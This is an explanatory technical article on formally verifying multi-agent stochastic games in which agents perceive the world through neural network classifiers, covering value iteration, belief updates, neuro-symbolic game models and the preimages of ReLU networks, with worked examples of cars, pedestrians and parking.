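# Formal verification of multi-agent games whose players perceive the world through neural networks

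## Stochastic games, beliefs and what a verified value is

A car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is standing near the kerb, and the car's controller has to choose an acceleration. The controller cannot directly know what the pedestrian will do, but it has a neural network that takes two successive positions of the pedestrian and outputs one of three labels: unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The pedestrian decides whether to step out at the same moment as the controller chooses, so neither sees the other's choice first. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos et al., 2023) models this as a game between car and pedestrian and computes how well the car can do when the pedestrian behaves in the worst possible way for it.

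The formal verification of games with neural perception is the branch of computer science that studies models in which several agents act at once in a continuous world, chance plays a part, and at least one agent learns about the world only through a trained network. The aim is to compute a value and prove it correct, usually together with a strategy that achieves it. The proof has to cover everything the other players could do within the model. The field draws on game theory from the 1950s and on probabilistic model checking, a verification technique with roots in the 1980s.

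The environment state is the true, continuous condition of the world, which in this example is the pedestrian's exact positions. A percept is the label the network outputs for an environment state, and the perception function is the fixed map from environment states to percepts. The car also has a local state, a small finite memory that here holds its speed.

### From one decision-maker to two

Suppose first that the pedestrian is a source of chance and not a player. The car then faces a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For example, a car that brakes at 30 km/h on a wet road might slow to 20 km/h at the next step with probability 0.9 and to 25 km/h with probability 0.1.

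A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history of play, and it may assign probabilities to actions ("brake with probability 0.7") instead of picking a single one. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state.

To compare strategies over an unlimited future, we add up their rewards with shrinking weights. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the discounted reward is r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. This keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − β), or 10 when β = 0.9. Discounting usually represents impatience, but Attia and Oliu-Barton point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that it can also represent a game that stops after each round with probability 1 − β. Because chance affects the outcome, we compare strategies by their expected discounted reward.

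*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) shows that a lone decision-maker with finitely many states and actions never needs to randomise, because some stationary strategy with one fixed action per state is always optimal. A player who faces an opponent may need to randomise.

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the two-player model. In each round, both players know the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. These actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state, and both players then learn the actions and the new state. Computer scientists call such games concurrent, to distinguish them from turn-based games, in which only one player acts in each state. A Markov decision process is the special case in which only one player ever has a choice of action.

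Whether players move in turn or simultaneously affects the computed values. *PRISM-games 3.0* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) computes the profit that two investors can secure against a hostile stock market that may bar them from investing. In the turn-based version, the market sees the investors' choices before it acts, so the profits are artificially low. The concurrent version removes that advantage.

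Most of the theory concerns zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the outcome is a single number that one player maximises and the other minimises. The value of the game is the number v such that the maximising player has a strategy that yields an expected discounted reward of at least v against every strategy of the opponent, and the minimising player has one that keeps the expected reward to at most v whatever the maximiser does. A strategy that secures the value is called a minimax strategy. A pedestrian can be modelled as the minimising player, even though real pedestrians do not try to get hit, because this gives a worst case without requiring a prediction of their behaviour.

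### A matrix game solved by hand

This example covers a single round, with invented payoffs for the car. The car gets −2 if it stops for someone who then waits, −10 if it hits someone, and 0 in the other two outcomes.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | −2 | 0 |
| Car drives on | 0 | −10 |

If the car always brakes, the pedestrian waits and the car gets −2. If it always drives on, the pedestrian crosses and the car gets −10. If the car brakes with probability p, its expected payoff is −2p against a pedestrian who waits and −10(1 − p) against one who crosses. The pedestrian will pick whichever is worse for the car, so the car does best by making the two equal. Solving 2p = 10 − 10p gives p = 5/6 and an expected payoff of −5/3. A pedestrian who waits with probability 5/6 limits the car's expected payoff to −5/3 whether it brakes or drives on, so the value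 of the game is −5/3.

Under this strategy the car drives on one time in six, which nobody would accept on a real road, because the payoffs penalise a collision too lightly. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 10, the car drives on about once in 500 rounds, and the value becomes −1.996, hardly better than the −2 secured by always braking. In both cases, randomising is optimal for the rewards the modeller chose.

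If the rows of the matrix are (a, b) and (b, a), the value is (a + b)/2, for any a and b. The row player can secure this much by picking each row with probability 1/2, since the expected payoff is then (a + b)/2 in both columns. The column player can prevent the row player from getting more by picking each column with probability 1/2, which makes the expected payoff (a + b)/2 in both rows. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match. This is the case a = 1, b = −1, so the value is 0. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) works the same example and gets the same value.

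A classical formula quoted by Attia and Oliu-Barton provides an independent check. It states that the value of any matrix game equals the determinant of some square submatrix divided by the sum of its cofactors. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, a), where a ≠ b, the whole matrix works as the submatrix. Its determinant is a² − b² and its cofactors add up to 2(a − b), so the value is (a + b)/2. For the car's matrix, the formula gives 20/(−12) = −5/3.

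Games with more actions can be solved with a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The linear program finds the largest number v, and the row probabilities, for which the average payoff in every column is at least v. Computers solve linear programs quickly, which matters because the method in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) repeatedly solves one for every state of a zero-sum game.

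### Value iteration

The repetition comes from the future. Suppose the players had a table V listing what each state is worth from the next round on. Then the current round in state s would be an ordinary matrix game, in which the entry for actions a₁ and a₂ is today's reward plus the discounted average worth of tomorrow's state. Nobody has the table at the start, so value iteration begins with a guess V₀, such as zero everywhere, and improves it:

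Vₖ₊₁(s) = value of the matrix game with entries r(s, a₁, a₂) + β · Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · Vₖ(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P gives their probabilities. One such recomputation is a backup.

A small game from Renault illustrates the process. Each player has two actions. If both play their first action, the reward is 0 and the game repeats. If exactly one player switches to the second action, the maximiser receives a reward of 1 in that round and every later one. If both switch, the reward is 0 in that round and every later one. With β = 0.75, a reward of 1 in every round has a total discounted value of 4, so the matrix has rows (0.75V, 4) and (4, 0), where V is the unknown value of the game. Starting from V = 0, successive backups give 2, 2.462, 2.600, 2.645 and 2.659. Renault's closed formula for this game, rescaled to match, gives 8/3, or about 2.667. The maximiser's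 optimal strategy is to play the first action with probability 2/3 in every round.

This works in general because of discounting. If two tables differ by at most d in any state, the average worth of tomorrow's state also differs by at most d, and multiplying by β leaves a difference of at most βd in each matrix entry. Adding c to every entry of a matrix game adds exactly c to its value, and adding at most c to each entry adds at most c. After one backup, the two tables therefore differ by at most βd, which makes the backup a contraction. Since a backup leaves the true value unchanged, each backup multiplies the error of any other table by β or less.

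It follows that exactly one table is left unchanged by a backup, and that iteration converges to it from any starting guess. Shapley proved this for finite games and also proved that both players have optimal stationary strategies. In the small game above, each backup cuts the error to about a third of its previous value, while the guarantee is only that the error falls to at most 0.75 times that value. A proof has to rely on the guarantee, though, and the number of backups it requires rises steeply as β approaches 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a target error of 0.01, 66 backups are enough for β = 0.9, but β = 0.99 requires 917.

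The contraction also provides a safe stopping rule. If the last backup changed no state by more than d, the table is within βd/(1 − β) of the true value. An undiscounted problem does not automatically provide such a rule. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that the usual criterion for these problems, stopping once the values barely change, can give inaccurate results.

### Beliefs

So far both players have known the state, but the car at the crossing observes only its own speed and the network's label. Many different positions of the pedestrian produce the same label. The car can instead hold a belief, a probability distribution over the environment states that fit what it has observed. The one-player version of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process.

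Bayes' rule updates a belief after each round. Suppose the current label is "likely", which fits two positions, and the car believes the pedestrian is near the kerb with probability 0.3 and further back with probability 0.7. The car assumes that a pedestrian moves forward with probability 0.8 from the near position and 0.2 from the far one. Moving forward leads from the near position into the road and from the far position to the kerb, and the network labels both of those places "very likely". A pedestrian who stays put keeps the label "likely", so if the next label is "very likely", the pedestrian must have moved forward. The probabilities of the two possible moves are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by this total gives the new belief, in which the pedestrian is in the road with probability about 0.63 and at the kerb with probability about 0.37.

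The perception function here is fixed and always gives the same label for the same environment state, unlike the unreliable sensors in most textbook examples of Bayesian updating. The car's uncertainty comes from the coarse labels and from the pedestrian's choices. The second source makes games harder than single-agent problems, because the car's correct belief after a given label depends on the pedestrian's strategy, which is what the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 describe.

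Beliefs also enlarge the problem. Even with two hidden positions, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so no table can have a row for every belief. The later theory uses α-functions instead, each of which records the payoff of one fixed plan from every state.

### The classifier

The network in these models is nearly always a ReLU classifier. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to every entry. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities. The percept is the class with the highest probability, with a fixed rule for ties. The weights stay constant after training.

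Consider a toy network that receives a pedestrian's previous distance from the road, x₁, and current distance, x₂. Its single hidden unit computes the pedestrian's progress towards the road, h = max(0, x₁ − x₂). If the score for "likely" is h and the score for "unlikely" is always 0.5, the label is "likely" exactly when x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5, so the border between the two labels is a straight line. In larger networks of such units, once we fix which units output zero, every score is a linear function of the input, and the inputs that share a label form a polytope, a set with flat sides. There are finitely many patterns of zero and nonzero units, so finitely many polytopes cover the whole input space. This makes it much easier to reason exactly about the network's labels over a continuous world.

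### Proof against every opponent

Formal verification establishes by computation that a mathematical model has a precisely stated property. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys the probabilistic kind, in which an algorithm takes a model with random behaviour and a property written in a formal logic, then decides whether the property holds or computes the relevant probability. For games, a typical property is that a car can stop safely with probability at least 0.99 "regardless of the actions of other road users", as Kwiatkowska and colleagues put it in their 2020 article on concurrent games. Strategy synthesis uses the same calculation to produce a strategy that achieves the bound.

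If 3,000 simulated runs produce no collision, we can conclude with 95% confidence that collisions happen in fewer than about one run in a thousand, but only for the pedestrian behaviour that was simulated. In the matrix game above, a car that always drives on scores a perfect 0 in every test against a pedestrian who waits, yet its worst case is −10. One could test more pedestrians, but there are more than a million fixed scripts of waiting or crossing over 20 rounds, even before counting pedestrians who react to the car. Statistical model checking uses simulation to produce estimates with stated error margins. The 2025 survey finds that it works particularly well for models without open choices, usually over a limited time, but an opponent's moves are open choices. Value iteration accounts for all opponents at once because every backup includes the opponent's best reply.

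When an algorithm stops early, as it nearly always does in an infinite game, the verified result is an interval. A lower bound L means the maximising player has a strategy worth at least L against every opponent in the model. An upper bound U means no strategy can guarantee more than U. Both bounds apply to the average outcome, so a single run can turn out much worse.

Discounting also means that the value can't be read directly as a probability. Suppose a collision ends the game with a reward of −1, all other rewards are 0, and β = 0.9. A collision 20 steps ahead then contributes only −0.9²⁰, about −0.12, to the value. If all crashes happen at step 20, a value of −0.05 corresponds to a 41% chance of a crash, not 5%.

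For games with finitely many states, software can already do all this. PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, takes a description of the players and their possible moves, constructs every reachable state and then solves the game. For example, it can compute the probability with which one user of a shared radio channel can make sure of transmitting before a second user, whatever the second does. In a related study of the ALOHA protocol, the 2022 overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes a synthesised strategy that chooses at random when to send, to avoid collisions, but sends at once when the deadline is close or the other users have finished. PRISM-games mostly computes probabilities and undiscounted total rewards. PRISM itself added discounted rewards only recently, in version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, for Markov chains and Markov decision processes.

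In 2020, Kwiatkowska and colleagues solved a zero-sum game with 2,993,308 states in about 18 minutes on ordinary hardware, after taking about three minutes to build it. A game in which two robots cross a 10-by-10 grid had 159,202 states and took under two minutes. Solving the matrix games took most of the time, so the running time depends heavily on the number of actions per state.

A verification result holds only for the model that was checked. For example, in 2005 Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan conjectured which starting configurations make a self-stabilising network protocol slowest to settle. Probabilistic model checking supported the conjecture, but a general proof took more than ten years longer.

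The finite approach is awkward for the pedestrian's positions. The network receives four coordinates, and dividing each into 100 steps gives 100 million cells, about thirty times as many states as the largest of those 2020 games, even without the car's speed. The borders between labels also don't follow the grid lines, so some cells contain both positions labelled "likely" and positions labelled "unlikely", and any single label is wrong for part of the cell. A finer grid would still have such cells. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) reviewed the existing algorithms for concurrent games in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*. They found none that computed values over a continuous state space, and set out to divide the space along the network's own borders instead.

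## How a neural network becomes part of the game

When a neural network labels a pedestrian "likely to cross", another part of the car has to turn that label into an acceleration. In the systems this field studies, that part follows explicit rules. Yan and colleagues named their 2022 model of such systems the neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game (NS-CSG), where "neuro" refers to the network and "symbolic" to the rules. Separating the two keeps the network small, because it does not have to learn to drive. It also leaves the driving decisions open, so an algorithm can search for the best ones.

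The running example is a parking game. A red car and a blue car drive at the same speed in a square with sides of length 4. The square contains two parking spots, and both cars know the spots' locations. Red has chosen one of the spots and tries to park there without a crash. The game is zero-sum, so blue has the opposite objective, to crash into red and keep it from parking. A neural network takes the coordinates of a car or a spot and outputs one of the 16 cells in a 4-by-4 grid.

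### The components

An NS-CSG consists of two agents and an environment. The subscript i stands for agent 1 (red) or agent 2 (blue).

| Component | What it is | In the parking game |
|---|---|---|
| Local states, Locᵢ | The agent's finite memory | Red: its currently chosen spot. Blue: a single dummy state |
| Percepts, Perᵢ | Finitely many labels | A pair of cells, one for each car |
| Environment states, S_E | A closed, infinite set of real vectors | The exact coordinates of both cars |
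| Permitted actions, Δᵢ | The actions open to the agent, given its local state and percept | Up, down, left and right, plus park if the car's perceived cell contains a spot |
| Perception function, obsᵢ | A map from both local states and the environment state to a percept | The network, applied to each car's position |
| Local transitions, δᵢ | Probabilities of the next local state, given the agent's local state, its percept and both actions | Red sometimes switches to the other spot |
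| Environment transitions, δ_E | The next environment state, given the current one and both actions | Each car moves 0.5 in its chosen direction, or stays put if that would take it out of the square |

The environment state can influence the permitted actions and the local transitions only through the percept. For example, red's rules determine whether blue is closer to the chosen spot by comparing cells, not coordinates.

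The perception function may depend on local states, although in the parking game it does not. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) suggests a car that switches to a more accurate sensor as it approaches its spot. In the basic definition, the environment is deterministic, so all the randomness in the game comes from the agents' local transitions and randomised strategies. The results extend to environments where each move has finitely many possible outcomes.

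The parking game comes with two perception functions. One is a linear classifier whose borders are the grid lines at 1, 2 and 3. It assigns points on a border to the cell on the left or below. The other is a network with one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs, whose learned borders are irregular.

### One round of play

In the version with straight borders, suppose red's chosen spot is at (2.5, 3.5), in the third column and fourth row, or cell (3, 4). The other spot is at (0.5, 0.5), in cell (1, 1). Red is at (3.6, 1.8), in cell (4, 2), and blue is at (3.7, 3.4), in cell (4, 4).

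Neither car is in a cell with a spot, so neither may park. The cars choose their actions simultaneously. Suppose red goes up and blue goes left. Red then updates its local state. If both cars are approaching red's chosen spot and blue's perceived cell is closer to that spot's cell than red's own is, red changes its choice with probability 0.5. Otherwise it keeps its choice. Here red's cell is √5 (about 2.24) from the spot's cell and blue's is 1 away, so red changes its choice with probability 0.5.

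Meanwhile the environment moves red to (3.6, 2.3) and blue to (3.2, 3.4). Finally, the perception function maps the new positions to new percepts. Red is now in cell (4, 3) and blue is still in cell (4, 4). The round therefore ends in one of two states, each with probability 0.5, which differ only in the spot red has chosen.

In general, if the agents play the joint action α, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

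δ(s, α)(s′) = δ₁(s₁, α)(loc₁′) · δ₂(s₂, α)(loc₂′)

where sᵢ is agent i's local state and percept, and locᵢ′ is its next local state. This holds if s′ contains the environment state that δ_E prescribes and the percepts that go with it. Every other s′ has probability zero. Since each agent has only finitely many local states, only finitely many next states are possible, and in the parking game there are never more than two. The average over next states in a value iteration backup is therefore a short sum, even though the game is continuous. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many states to back up.

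The order of events can vary. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), the agents observe at the start of each round, and the new percept affects the local transitions in that same round.

### Percept-compatible states

A state of the game combines two local states, two percepts and an environment state, but most combinations are impossible. If red is at (3.6, 1.8), its perceived cell cannot be (1, 1), because the perception function maps that position to (4, 2). Yan and colleagues keep only the percept-compatible states, in which each agent's stored percept equals the output of its perception function. In the parking game, any given positions of the two cars are compatible with exactly one of the 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs of perceived cells.

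Without this restriction, the game would include states in which an agent acts on a label that its network never outputs there. The values of those states would not correspond to anything that can happen. Excluding them is safe because every round ends with a new perception, so a game that starts in a percept-compatible state only reaches other percept-compatible states.

Percepts add no information to the full state, because the local states and true positions already determine them. They matter only because the rules of the game refer to them.

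### What a misperception can change

In the parking game, the rewards also depend on percepts. Two cars count as having crashed if red perceives them in the same cell. Red gets −1000 in any state where the cars have crashed before red has reached its chosen spot. It gets 1000 if it is alone in the spot's cell, 500 if it is there with blue, and 0 in all other states. Because rewards are attached to states, red collects 1000 again in every round that it stays there alone. With a discount factor of 0.6, the discounted total can reach 1000/(1 − 0.6) = 2500.

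In this basic model, a strategy maps the full state, including the true coordinates, to probabilities over actions. A car can therefore act on information that its network does not provide. Yan and colleagues assumed full observability because no general algorithms existed for computing values when both players have partial information. They presented this game as a step towards that harder problem.

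Under this assumption, a misperception can still do harm by removing an action or by permitting one that makes no sense. If the network assigns a position right next to the parking spot to a neighbouring cell, a car there cannot park, even if its strategy uses the exact coordinates. If the cell borders are straight and the spot is in the middle of its cell, a car may park up to 0.71 away from the spot.

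A misperception can also corrupt an agent's memory. If the network wrongly places blue closer to the spot, red may give up a spot it would have reached first. This switch is part of the rules, so red's strategy cannot overrule it and can only avoid triggering it, for example by driving in another direction for a round.

Finally, a misperception can distort the score. With straight borders, cars at (2.05, 2.05) and (2.95, 2.95) are 1.27 apart and count as crashed, while cars at (2.98, 2.5) and (3.02, 2.5) are 0.04 apart and do not. Red therefore receives no penalty for a real collision that the network fails to detect. The parking game has this problem, but not every NS-CSG does, because the definition also permits rewards based on true positions, as long as they are piecewise constant. For example, the modeller could set the reward to −1000 whenever the cars' coordinates differ by less than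 0.2 in both directions.

The model does not capture the most familiar kind of harm, in which an agent chooses badly because it does not know where things are. Suppose a pedestrian in one position is about to wait and in another is about to cross, and the car's network gives both positions the same label. With the payoffs from the earlier matrix game, a car that knows the true position drives on in the first case, brakes in the second and always gets 0. If the car has only the label and the two positions are equally likely, it can do no better than brake, which yields −2 if the pedestrian waits and 0 if the pedestrian crosses, for an average of −1. The fully observed game assigns the car a value of 0, so it leaves out the average loss of 1 caused by the coarse label.

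If only the maximising player had to rely on percepts, the fully observed value would be an upper limit on what that player could secure. If both players had to rely on percepts, the true value could be higher or lower than the fully observed value.

The model also leaves out errors that vary from one occasion to the next, such as a camera failing in glare, unless the modeller includes the glare in the environment state.

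### Who sees what

In two later models, an agent can base its decisions only on what it has observed: the single-agent neuro-symbolic partially observable Markov decision process (NS-POMDP) and the one-sided neuro-symbolic partially observable stochastic game (NS-POSG).

| Model | Players | What the agent with the network knows | What the opponent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observed game (NS-CSG) | Two, each with a network | The environment state, both local states and both percepts | The same |
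| Single agent with hidden state (NS-POMDP) | One | Its own local states, percepts and actions, past and present | There is no opponent |
| One-sided game (NS-POSG) | Two, one with a network | Its own local states, percepts and actions, past and present | The environment state, the other agent's local state and percept, and both agents' past actions |

For the single-agent model, Yan and colleagues removed the blue car from the parking game. The remaining car knows its perceived cell and its preferred spot, but not its coordinates. It may park only in the cell of its preferred spot, where it receives a reward of 1000. If the other spot's cell is closer, the car changes its preference with probability 0.5. Each move now covers a distance of 1, and a move to the left or right also carries the car one unit upwards with probability 0.2. This drift makes the car less certain of its position.

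The crossing from the previous section is a one-sided game. The pedestrian knows the car's speed and the label that the car's network has just output, which is more than any real pedestrian could know. Yan and colleagues gave the pedestrian this knowledge to get a worst-case analysis of the car's decisions. The pedestrian needs no network, percepts or local state of its own. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) uses the same division of information.

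In both models, a coarse label can lower the agent's value, but a wrong label does not do so merely by being wrong, because the agent's beliefs rely on an exact map of which states produce which label. If we swapped the labels "likely" and "unlikely" in every state, the agent could still distinguish the same sets of states, and its value would not change unless the permitted actions, transitions or rewards referred to the labels by name. Designers rarely know a network's errors this precisely, so even these models can overestimate how well an agent will do if it takes its labels at face value.

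### From many agents to two coalitions

The definition extends to any number of agents, each with its own local states, percepts and network. For a zero-sum analysis, Kwiatkowska and colleagues divide the players into two coalitions with opposite objectives and treat each coalition as a single player. A coalition's action consists of one action for each member. If three cars play against one and each car has five actions, the matrix game in each state has 5³ = 125 rows and 5 columns.

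Treating a coalition as one player assumes that its members coordinate perfectly. Suppose two guards and an intruder each choose one of two doors at the same time, and the guards succeed only if they both choose the intruder's door. If the guards act as one player, they can toss one coin and go to the same door, which succeeds with probability 1/2. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they succeed with probability 1/4, and no other way of randomising separately guarantees more. A value computed for a coalition is therefore achievable only if its members share a source of randomness or can coordinate in some other way.

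Treating the opposing coalition as a single player is cautious, since uncoordinated opponents can do no more damage than coordinated ones. In a fully observed game, the members of a coalition all have the same information. If each member had only its own percepts, treating them as a single player would also assume that they share those percepts instantly.

Every agent must belong to one of the two coalitions. The modeller must therefore treat a bystander with no stake in the outcome as either a helper or an adversary, and a cautious modeller will choose adversary.

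### How the model differs from its neighbours

In an end-to-end design, a single network maps what an agent senses directly to an action. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify systems of such agents, including agents whose networks remember past observations. Training has already fixed every decision, so there is no strategy to compute, and verification only checks whether every possible run of the system satisfies a requirement, such as staying in a safe region forever. The environment has a set of possible next states but no probabilities for them, so the result is yes or no rather than an expected reward. The value of an NS-CSG instead measures how good a controller we could build around a given network, so it does not describe a controller already trained end to end.

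An ordinary partially observed model with a continuous state space usually has a noisy sensor. If two positions are equally likely and the sensor is right 90% of the time, a reading shifts the belief to 0.9 and 0.1. In a neuro-symbolic model, a percept instead rules out every state that does not produce it, but by itself leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining states unchanged.

Yan and colleagues regard the storage of percepts as the key difference from an ordinary model, which could also use a deterministic, noise-free network as its sensor. In their model, the agent keeps the percept as part of its state, where it affects which actions the agent may take and how its memory changes. They concede that deterministic perception with finitely many labels is limiting, but argue that it suits tasks such as object detection and localisation. Other researchers replace the network with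 a probabilistic model, as in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025).

The model most similar to the NS-CSG is the neural interpreted system, which Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues introduced in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020). Each of its agents also has a private state, a percept that comes from a neural network, and explicit rules for its permitted actions. As in an NS-CSG, in each round the agents act, the states change, and then the agents observe. Unlike in an NS-CSG, the private states and percepts may take infinitely many values, and nothing in the model is probabilistic.

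Akintunde and colleagues ask whether a group of agents can bring about some condition after k steps, whatever the other agents do. In matching pennies, neither player can force a win. Modelling this as a stochastic game gives more information, because the game's value of 0 shows that the contest is even.

A strategy in a neural interpreted system depends only on the agent's own private state and percept, but it may list several actions for the same private state and percept. The group succeeds if, in each global state, some listed action works, so it can list every permitted action and then choose as if it knew the whole state. The system therefore has the same main limitation as the fully observed NS-CSG.

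The check itself uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU that outputs y = max(0, z) fits this format with the help of a variable d that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value z can take, positive or negative:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M·d, y ≤ z + M·(1 − d)

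The constraints force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. The solver receives such constraints for every unit of every network at every step, together with the rules of movement and the negation of the required property. Any solution it finds contains a starting state from which the property fails. If no solution exists, the property holds for every permitted starting state. The program can grow exponentially with k, and without a limit on the number of steps the problem is undecidable.

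The test case has two aircraft on a possible collision course. Every second, a neural collision-avoidance system issues one of nine advisories to each pilot, such as "do not climb", and the pilot chooses an acceleration. The system uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units. A single evaluation can therefore add up to 315 binary variables.

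Yan and colleagues later modelled the same aircraft as an NS-CSG. The local states of an NS-CSG must be finite in number, so the climb rates, which had been the pilots' private states, appear only in the environment state. Each pilot's local state is now a level of trust in the advisories, from 1 to 4, which rises or falls probabilistically depending on whether the pilot complies. A neural interpreted system cannot express these probabilities.

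*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends neural interpreted systems to any number of agents built from one template. It reduces verification to checking systems with a bounded number of agents, so a finite computation can cover groups of every size.

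## The preimage: which states the network reports alike

We normally run a neural network forwards, giving it a state and reading off a label. Solving a game over a continuous world also requires the opposite: given a label, find every state that produces it. An algorithm can then treat all those states together instead of one at a time. The set of states that the perception function f sends to a percept p is the preimage of p:

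f⁻¹(p) = {x : f(x) = p}

Every state has exactly one percept, so the preimages of all the percepts divide the state space without gaps or overlaps. If the perception function f depends on the agent's local state, each local state has its own division. Infinitely many states usually share a percept, so the preimage notation does not imply that f has an inverse.

### A classifier on a line

Let the state be a single number x between 0 and 4, the distance in metres to an obstacle. A network with two ReLUs computes the score

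g(x) = relu(x − 1) − 3 relu(x − 3) − 1

where relu(z) = max(0, z). The percept is "far" if g(x) is positive and "near" otherwise. The first ReLU switches on at x = 1 and the second at x = 3, which gives three cases.

| Range of x | relu(x − 1) | relu(x − 3) | g(x) | Where the percept is "far" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Nowhere |
| 1 to 3 | x − 1 | 0 | x − 2 | Above 2 |
| 3 to 4 | x − 1 | x − 3 | 7 − 2x | Below 3.5 |

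The preimage of "far" is therefore the open interval (2, 3.5), and the preimage of "near" is [0, 2] together with [3.5, 4].

The upper "near" interval is an error, because the network labels an obstacle at 3 metres "far" but one at 3.8 metres "near". A player who observes "near" has to allow for both intervals, even though they are 1.5 metres apart.

Trained networks can make errors of this kind. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) describes a highly accurate network whose map of advisories contains islands of "strong right turn" surrounded by "weak right turn". A pilot flying through such an island could see the advice weaken and then strengthen again while the danger was still receding.

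When a network has more than two or three inputs, we can only view slices of a preimage. Yan and colleagues plotted slices for the pedestrian classifier, which has four inputs. A pedestrian who is standing still or moving away from the road generally gets the label "unlikely to cross", as one would hope. But the borders between the labels are irregular, and finding them requires analysing the network.

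### Why the pieces are polytopes

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which units are on and which are off (outputting zero). Each pattern of on and off units is defined by linear inequalities in the state x, so the states that share a pattern form a polytope. Within that polytope, the network outputs a given class where that class's score is at least as high as every other score. With c classes, this adds c − 1 linear inequalities, which cut out a smaller polytope. There are finitely many patterns, so the preimage of each class is a finite union of polytopes.

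In the example, the two units have four possible on/off patterns, but only three occur, because no x is both below 1 and above 3. The cuts at 2 and 3.5 divide those three intervals into five pieces. Merging neighbours with the same label leaves the three regions [0, 2], (2, 3.5) and [3.5, 4]. Yan and colleagues use the division with the fewest regions, but require each region to be connected, so a percept can have several. In two or more dimensions, merging two polytopes can produce a notched shape that is not a polytope, so software often stores the pieces separately.

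The final conversion of scores into probabilities is not piecewise linear, but it never changes which class scores highest, so we can leave it out when computing preimages. Matoba and Fleuret also show how to rewrite convolution and max-pooling, two common operations in image networks, as linear and ReLU layers. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid make the preimage's borders curved, so polytopes can only approximate it.

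At x = 2 and x = 3.5 the score is zero, so the rule "far only if positive" assigns both points to "near". For the parking network, Yan and colleagues break ties by choosing the tied cell that ranks highest in a fixed order of the 16 cells. Some of the resulting polytopes include a given face and others do not.

Borders have no volume, but a game can still reach states on them. A robot that starts at 0 and moves in steps of 0.5 stops at the borders 2 and 3.5. Ties can also fill a whole region. If we replaced the −1 in the score with 0, g would be zero everywhere from 0 to 1, and the tie-breaking rule alone would decide the label there.

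### Other questions about the same network

Much of the research on verifying neural networks addresses questions other than finding the preimage. Forward reachability computes the outputs that a set of inputs can produce. In the example, inputs from 0 to 4 produce scores from −1 to 1, so we know that both labels occur but not which inputs receive each label.

A local robustness check determines whether the label stays the same within a given distance of one input. At x = 3, the label is constant within a distance of 0.4 but not within 0.6. The preimage gives the results of all such checks at once, and shows that the nearest change of label to x = 3 is at 3.5.

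Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, compared the two approaches on a network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. For one range of states, a leading robustness verifier took 6.9 seconds to show that the network does not always choose the same push. Their tool took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes in which the network always chooses the same push, and together these cover about 95% of the states where it chooses that push.

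"Forward reachability" can also refer to the states that a whole system may enter over time. Matoba and Fleuret use preimages to compute these states. For each advisory, they intersect the currently reachable states with the advisory's preimage, apply the aircraft's possible movements under that advisory, and combine the results. Value iteration also needs the preimage of a given region under the game's transition function, which is the set of states that move into that region.

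### Why a fixed grid misplaces the border

A simpler approach is to divide the state space into equal cells and give each cell one label. On the line, suppose the cells have width 2 and we run the network at their endpoints, 0, 2 and 4. All three points are "near", so the "far" region disappears. With cells of width 1, the cell from 3 to 4 contains both labels. If we use its midpoint, the whole cell becomes "near", and if we use its left endpoint, it becomes "far". Either choice is wrong for half of the cell.

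Cells of width 0.5 fit only because the example has round numbers. If training had produced a constant of −1.1 instead of −1, the borders would be at 2.1 and 3.45. A grid of width 0.1 would then match the lower border but not the upper one.

An analyst can make a grid sound by giving each mixed cell every label that occurs in it. Julian and Kochenderfer used this approach in 2019 to study aircraft collision avoidance, as Matoba and Fleuret recount. If an aircraft might be in a mixed cell, the analysis follows all the advisories it could receive there. The analysis includes every reachable state, but also some unreachable ones. These lead to more unreachable states at the next step, so a small error can grow. The method could not rule out near collisions under some realistic settings.

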